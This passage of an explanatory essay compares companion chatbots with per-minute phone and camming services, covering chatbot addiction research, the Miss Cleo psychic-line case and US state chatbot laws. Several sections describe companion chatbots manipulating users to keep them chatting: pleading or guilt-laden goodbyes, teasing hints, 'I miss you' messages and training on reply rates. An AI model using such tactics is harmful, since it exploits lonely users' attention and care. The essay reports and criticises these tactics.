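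Shen and colleagues searched for posts about addiction, so their study can't show how common the problem is. Critics of the idea of chatbot addiction say there is too little evidence that heavy use stops people from functioning, and warn against treating an everyday habit as an illness. In the posts, people say their lives have suffered, which partly answers this criticism. But nobody examined them, and someone may call himself addicted because he feels guilty about a hobby.

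The study also found that what helped people stop seemed to depend on their pattern of use. People hooked on role-play, for example, may do better if they find another activity to replace it. This fits the idea that people can get hooked on chatbots for quite different reasons, so measuring only hours or only attachment would miss some people in trouble.

### Losing money and losing time

A camming customer who buys twenty minutes a day at $3 a minute spends about $1,800 a month. His bank statements show exactly how much he has spent, and his wife may notice too. If he borrows the money, he will still owe it long after he stops watching. Chaturbate's unhappy viewers described this financial harm more concretely than any other.

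A chatbot user on a $10 monthly plan who talks for two hours a day spends about 60 hours a month in the app. How much he loses by this depends on what he would otherwise have done with the time, which his phone doesn't record. He can cancel the plan in a minute, but if he has neglected his friends for a year, they may have stopped calling.

A user may also be giving the chatbot care that he would otherwise give to people. De Freitas suggests chatbots that seem needy or upset, such as those that plead with users not to leave, draw on the same instinct that makes people look after a child or a pet. An elderly widower might be especially open to this. If De Freitas is right, the user stays partly out of duty and has less care left for anyone else, but researchers haven't yet tested this.

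The contrast isn't complete, since open rooms are free to watch and some chatbots charge for gifts or calls. Still, a study of harm would need to measure both spending and hours, because a subscriber to a flat-priced chatbot mostly stands to lose things other than money, while another customer can be harmed by spending $500 in an evening.

### What a decisive trial would randomise

To find out whether companion chatbots help or harm people overall, researchers would have to randomise access. They could recruit people who want a companion but haven't tried one, and assign them to get one immediately, to wait, or to text with a human peer. The peer group is useful because a chatbot could easily do better than no company. The trial should last at least six months, because four weeks is a short time for people to lose touch with friends.

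To test whether staying longer does harm, and not just whether access does, researchers could take subscribers who already talk for two hours a day and limit a random half of them to 30 minutes. If the limited group ended up seeing more of their friends and feeling less lonely, the extra ninety minutes had been harming them, whereas greater loneliness would mean the time had been helping. The researchers would have to wait a few months before judging, since people who have just lost most of their time with a companion may be unhappy for a while whatever the long-term effect.

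Researchers would also have to randomise the features that build attachment. They could ethically remove the pleading goodbyes, relationship levels and "I miss you" messages for a random half of existing users, whereas giving lonely people a more manipulative companion would be hard to justify. Combined with the time limit, this would create four groups and let researchers separate the effects of attachment from those of long hours.

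Such a trial would need about 1,600 people in each of its two groups to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in loneliness, which is small but would matter across millions of users. Some people would get round a time limit by opening another app. If half of the people given a limit did this, the measured effect would halve and the trial would need four times as many people.

Large companion chatbot companies have enough users for such a trial. CHAI's thirty-day tests in 2023 were big enough, and the company could have added a few questions about loneliness. A camming site could run a similar trial by offering a random half of its paying members a monthly spending limit, then asking both halves about their debts and loneliness six months later.

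## Could rules written for per-minute phone lines protect chatbot users?

Researchers have yet to run the trials that could show whether long hours with a companion chatbot do harm, but US states are already passing laws on the subject. The older rules for 900 numbers offer a useful comparison. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, Americans could call these numbers to reach a psychic, a party line or someone selling phone sex, usually paying by the minute. Before webcams, these calls were probably the closest thing to a private cam show.

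### Why Congress put the price first

Congress regulated 900 numbers mainly because of surprise bills. Callers "did not always know how much the call would cost", according to a guide from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The *Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act* (1992) opens with findings that describe a billion-dollar industry in which many firms offered something useful and some misled their customers, but do not mention sex, loneliness or attachment.

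Congress left the details to the FTC, whose rules took effect in November 1993. The 1998 edition of the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Pursuant to the Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act*, known as the 900-Number Rule, sets out the requirements for a call. A caller to a $4.99-a-minute psychic line first heard a recorded message that named the company and the price, and told callers under 18 to get a parent's permission. After a tone, the caller had three seconds to hang up without charge.

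The phone bill had to list the date, time and length of each call. A customer who thought the bill was wrong had 60 days to dispute it and could withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. Companies could not aim 900-number services at children under 12 unless the services were educational. Congress also barred phone companies from cutting off anyone's line over unpaid 900 charges, and required them to offer to block 900 numbers where they could.

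Companies could leave out the recorded message if the whole call cost $2 or less, and they could let frequent callers skip it, except in the 30 days after a price rise. These exceptions matter for a comparison with chatbots because the customers most likely to be attached to a line could call without hearing its price.

Congress also told the FTC to consider requiring a beep during live group calls, so that callers would notice time passing. The FTC's standards for these services don't require one. More than thirty years later, some chatbot laws require a reminder for much the same purpose.

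### Miss Cleo and the call average

In February 2002 the FTC sued two Florida companies behind a psychic line. Their television advertisements featured "Miss Cleo", a tarot reader who seemed to answer callers' questions in three or four minutes. The advertisements promised a free reading, but only about the first three minutes were free, and each minute after that usually cost $4.99.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2002) describes how the companies rewarded long calls. They typically paid their psychic readers by the minute and tracked each reader's "call average", or how long the reader kept a typical caller on the line. Their computer sent new calls to the readers with the highest averages first. Readers with lower averages got fewer calls and sometimes less pay. They could lose the work altogether if their average fell below a minimum, often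 twelve or fifteen minutes, which was longer than Miss Cleo's readings on television.

According to the FTC, psychic readers stretched calls by slowly spelling back the caller's name and address, often until the free minutes had run out, and by giving vague answers and drawing out the reading. *Psychic Hotline Settles Fraud Charges* (2002), a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times, says customers paid an average of $60 for a supposedly free call. At $4.99 a minute, that buys twelve minutes, or fifteen with the free ones, which is close to the minimum the companies set.

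In Refinery29's *What It Was Like Working For A Billion-Dollar Sham*, a woman who worked as a reader for three weeks in 2001 remembers a higher minimum of 24 minutes. She found it easy to meet because most of her callers "were lonely and wanted someone to talk to". Some seemed to call once or twice a week. Her last caller, an elderly woman with money troubles, believed that Miss Cleo had been exchanging personal emails with her and had told her to call that day.

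The psychic reader recalls earning $7.25 an hour. If she spent the whole hour on calls, she made about 12 cents a minute while her callers paid four or five dollars a minute. A cam performer who gets 35% of the price of a private show gains much more directly from making it longer. The psychic line evidently didn't need to share much of the money to get long calls, because it controlled which reader got the next one.

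This is better evidence of a reward for length than anything researchers have found on camming sites, where performers can only guess whether time in private shows raises their rank, but it still comes mostly from one side. ABC News' *Feds Accuse Miss Cleo Hot Lines of Fraud* reported that the companies maintained their practices were lawful. No court tested the allegations at trial. The companies settled in November 2002, agreeing to forgive an estimated $500 million in charges, pay the FTC $5 million and leave the pay-per-call business.

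The case also shows a limit of the 900-Number Rule. Callers heard the recorded price before they reached a reader, and many ran up large bills anyway. But the FTC alleged that readers then told callers that their free minutes hadn't expired, or that time on hold cost nothing, so the case wasn't a fair test of an honest warning. The FTC's charges concerned false promises of free readings, lies about cost, debts that people didn't owe and sales calls that people couldn't stop. They didn't cover the call average, so a company that stated its prices honestly could presumably have kept ranking its readers by how long they held lonely people on the phone.

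### What the chatbot laws cover

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

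California's first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), does little more than this. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and it must try to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version would have also required companies to take steps against giving rewards at unpredictable intervals and encouraging people to use the chatbot more. The final law contains neither provision.

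Washington and Oregon have since taken up that idea, and so has California in a second law, SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. The table compares five of the chatbot laws with the 900-Number Rule. Its sources are the texts of the two California laws, Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) for Washington and Oregon, and Rijo and MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) for New York.

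| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Price | Time | Disclosure | Design of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900-Number Rule | Took effect in 1993 | Cost stated in advertisements and before the call | Charges stop when the caller hangs up | Company, service and need for parental permission | Nothing |
| California SB 243 | In force | Nothing | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | AI notice if users might be misled | Self-harm; for minors, sexual material |
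| New York | In force | Nothing | No limit | AI notice every three hours | Self-harm |
| Washington HB 2225 | Starts 1 January 2027 | For minors, no requests to spend money to keep the relationship | For minors, no discouraging of breaks | AI notice every three hours, or every hour for minors | Self-harm; for minors, manipulative praise, romance, guilt and isolation |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Nothing | Break reminder every three hours for minors | AI notice if users might be misled | Self-harm; for minors, variable rewards, romance and guilt |
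| California SB 1119 | Main duties start 1 July 2027 | For children, same as Washington | For children, one hour a session and two hours a day unless a parent changes it | Repeated AI notices for children | For children, flattery, romance and claims to have feelings |

The phone rule mostly regulated price, which the chatbot laws hardly touch. Where they do, they restrict what the chatbot may write about spending, not how the company charges. The stricter chatbot rules protect only minors. Adults in any of these states get a notice that the companion is an AI, and help if they mention suicide.

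California may also have left a gap. SB 1119 deletes the earlier law's break reminder for minors, as the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) shows. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, as is usual for laws signed in 2026, neither law will require companies to remind minors to take breaks until the new duties begin in July.

### A price warning under a flat fee

The 900-Number Rule would suit chatbots that charge by the minute. CarynAI's customers, who paid $1 a minute, were in much the same position as Miss Cleo's, and stating the price and giving them a few free seconds to leave would have cost the company almost nothing. The rule would also help where a site obscures the price by charging in its own currency. If a private show costs 30 tokens a minute and the customer bought 200 tokens for $20.99, the warning would have to give the price as $3.15 a minute.

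Regulators would need to rewrite the $2 exception. A companion app that sells messages for a few cents each could argue that every message is a separate purchase and that it never has to give a warning, even if the user spends $40 in an evening. A rule that counted total spending per session would prevent this.

A price warning does very little for someone on a flat subscription. He knew when he signed up that he would pay $10 a month, and hearing the price again before each conversation gives him no information about the sixty hours he is about to spend chatting. His bill doesn't grow as he talks, so it gives him no reason to leave. The warning might even encourage him to stay by reminding him that the next hour is free.

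The itemised phone bill would transfer better. Under the 900-Number Rule, a customer could see that he had called a psychic eleven times in March and how long the calls lasted. A companion app could send a similar statement a week before each renewal, with the hours the user had spent and a button to cancel. The user would see it while deciding whether to pay for another month, instead of in the middle of a conversation. None of the laws in the table requires such a statement for adults. People might not act on it, but it would at least show flat-rate subscribers how much time they are giving up.

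Regulators could give chatbot users a more generous right to dispute charges than camming customers have, because no performer loses money when a chatbot company gives a refund. When a camming customer has a payment reversed, the performer may lose money for work already done. But the phone rule covered billing errors, such as wrong amounts and calls the customer never made. It would not help a man who got the conversation he paid for but wishes he had spent the time with his friends.

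### Reminders and daily limits

A break reminder every three hours will miss most heavy use. A boy who talks to a character from eight until ten every night never triggers it. In draft rules on human-like AI services published in December 2025, China's internet regulator called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as children. The boy would see that reminder just as he was logging off.

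SB 1119 is stricter because it limits a child's time rather than just mentioning it. Each session has to end after an hour, and the child has to stop for the day after two hours unless a parent has changed the settings. But Character.AI's users were already averaging roughly two hours a day, so the daily limit would restrain the heaviest users without changing much for a typical one. It also covers only the chatbots that one company controls, so a child who reaches it can open another company's app.

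Time limits do even less to curb attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' study, warm models strengthened people's wish for AI companionship in conversations of only five to ten minutes each weekday, well within any of these limits. A regular customer who talks to a performer for twenty minutes a day can also be deeply attached.

The notice that the companion is an AI is also unlikely to weaken a user's attachment. Replika already tells its users that it's an AI, according to its founder, but some of them were still distraught when the company changed the chatbot. The notice does help people who are confused about what they are talking to, and Washington usefully requires companies to take steps to stop a chatbot from contradicting it.

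One default in SB 1119 could affect attachment more directly, because a companion that doesn't remember past conversations is easier to give up. For children, the chatbot's memory of past conversations is off unless a parent turns it on, though users aged 16 and over may reopen old conversations.

### Rules on what a companion may write

Laws in Washington and Oregon come closest to addressing the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion chatbots' replies to a goodbye. From January, companies in both states must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from acting hurt, lonely or abandoned when a minor wants to leave. That should cover begging the minor to stay, and probably complaining that the minor is leaving too soon.

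The most effective tactic in the experiments, in which the companion hints that it has one more thing to tell the user, is harder to fit under these laws. It makes the user curious, without the companion acting hurt or making him feel guilty. Oregon's wording about guilt and sympathy doesn't obviously cover this, but Washington's and California's bans on discouraging breaks might. Companies that stop their companions from begging users to stay but keep the hints could therefore comply with part of the law and keep users chatting for longer than before.

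Other features raise similar questions. Washington restricts messages that prompt a minor to come back for companionship, and Seewa AI's "I miss you" emails seem to fit that description. California requires push notifications to be off by default for children, but an email may not count as one. Oregon's rule covers variable rewards, so an app may be allowed to give a fixed number of coins for opening it each day. Washington and California restrict chatbots from asking users to spend money as though it were necessary to maintain the relationship. The maker of an app such as Enjoy-AI Town, where gifts raise a character's intimacy level, could argue that users pay to advance the relationship and would keep it without paying.

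Lists like these regulate a chatbot's replies, but a company may still train its model on whether people write back. If begging is banned, training will tend to produce other replies that keep people writing. A rule aimed at the incentive would have stopped the psychic line from using average call length to decide who got work. For chatbots, such a rule would restrict training on conversation length. None of the laws in the table does this outright. Colorado's may come closer, since it requires reasonable measures against "optimizing a response that simulates emotional dependence" in conversations with minors. In August 2026, the state's attorney general proposed rules that would take account of how well a company had tested and monitored its chatbot.

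SB 1119 could also reveal how companions are trained. Before a company releases a new or substantially changed companion to children, it must assess the risks of its design, and independent auditors must check that it is complying with the law. An auditor could ask what the model was rewarded for, which was also the most important question about Miss Cleo's readers, but the law doesn't plainly require anyone to ask it.

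### The case against tighter rules

Adults can reasonably object to any of this spreading to them. The 900-Number Rule required companies to tell callers the price but didn't limit how long they could talk. A two-hour limit for adults would treat Rainy, who has 23 companions and still goes out with her friends, as though she had a problem. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, observes that these bills "seek to regulate loneliness". Lawmakers would find it hard to say how much artificial company is too much for a widower who has little other company.

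Rules about replies may also conflict with the right to free speech. Gluck thinks Oregon's limits on what a companion may express to a minor could raise First Amendment concerns. Washington's law has a clause that would preserve the rest if a court struck down part of it, but Oregon's does not. The definitions are also a problem, because "excessive praise" depends on who is judging, while a company can measure three hours exactly.

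Protecting only children avoids much of the argument about adults' freedom, but companies then have to know who is a child. SB 1119 lets them either find out a user's age, normally by asking the phone's operating system or app store for an age bracket, or treat everyone as a child. The second option would also deny adults simulated romance, so anyone who wants a romantic companion will probably have to use an app that checks their age.

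An age bracket reveals much less than a passport scan, but people tell companion chatbots things they tell nobody else, and every extra fact on file makes them easier to identify. The dispute over Character.AI's chats, in which dozens of attorneys general intervened, shows that a company's plans for its records can change after users have confided in it. Laws that apply only when a company knows a user is a minor don't require an age check, but they give the company a reason not to find out. Oregon's standard, which also covers companies that have "reason to believe" a user is a minor, falls somewhere between those laws and laws that require age checks.

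SB 1119 met little resistance on these grounds. The state Senate passed an earlier version by 39 votes to none, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that a social media law signed the same day was more controversial. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the social media law defined "addictive features" so broadly that it would in effect ban under-16s from social media. Lawmakers could make the same mistake with chatbots if they made the lists of forbidden replies much longer.

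The most practical objection is that there is little evidence reminders work. A user can dismiss one in a second, and someone who sees the same notice every night will probably stop reading it. The laws won't produce much evidence either. From July 2027, companies will have to report to California how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not how long people talked or whether anyone took a break after a reminder. A large company could find out within weeks whether reminders work by showing them to a random half of its adult users, at different times, and comparing how long each half stayed and how they felt.

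The phone rules also let a subscriber ask the phone company to block 900 numbers if he didn't trust himself or his teenage son not to call them. A companion app could similarly let an adult set his own daily limit and keep it in place until the next day. This would avoid several of these objections, because he would choose the limit before starting a conversation and wouldn't have to prove his age. It might suit the Reddit users who wrote that they had tried to stop using chatbots and started again, but it wouldn't help someone who doesn't think he needs a limit.
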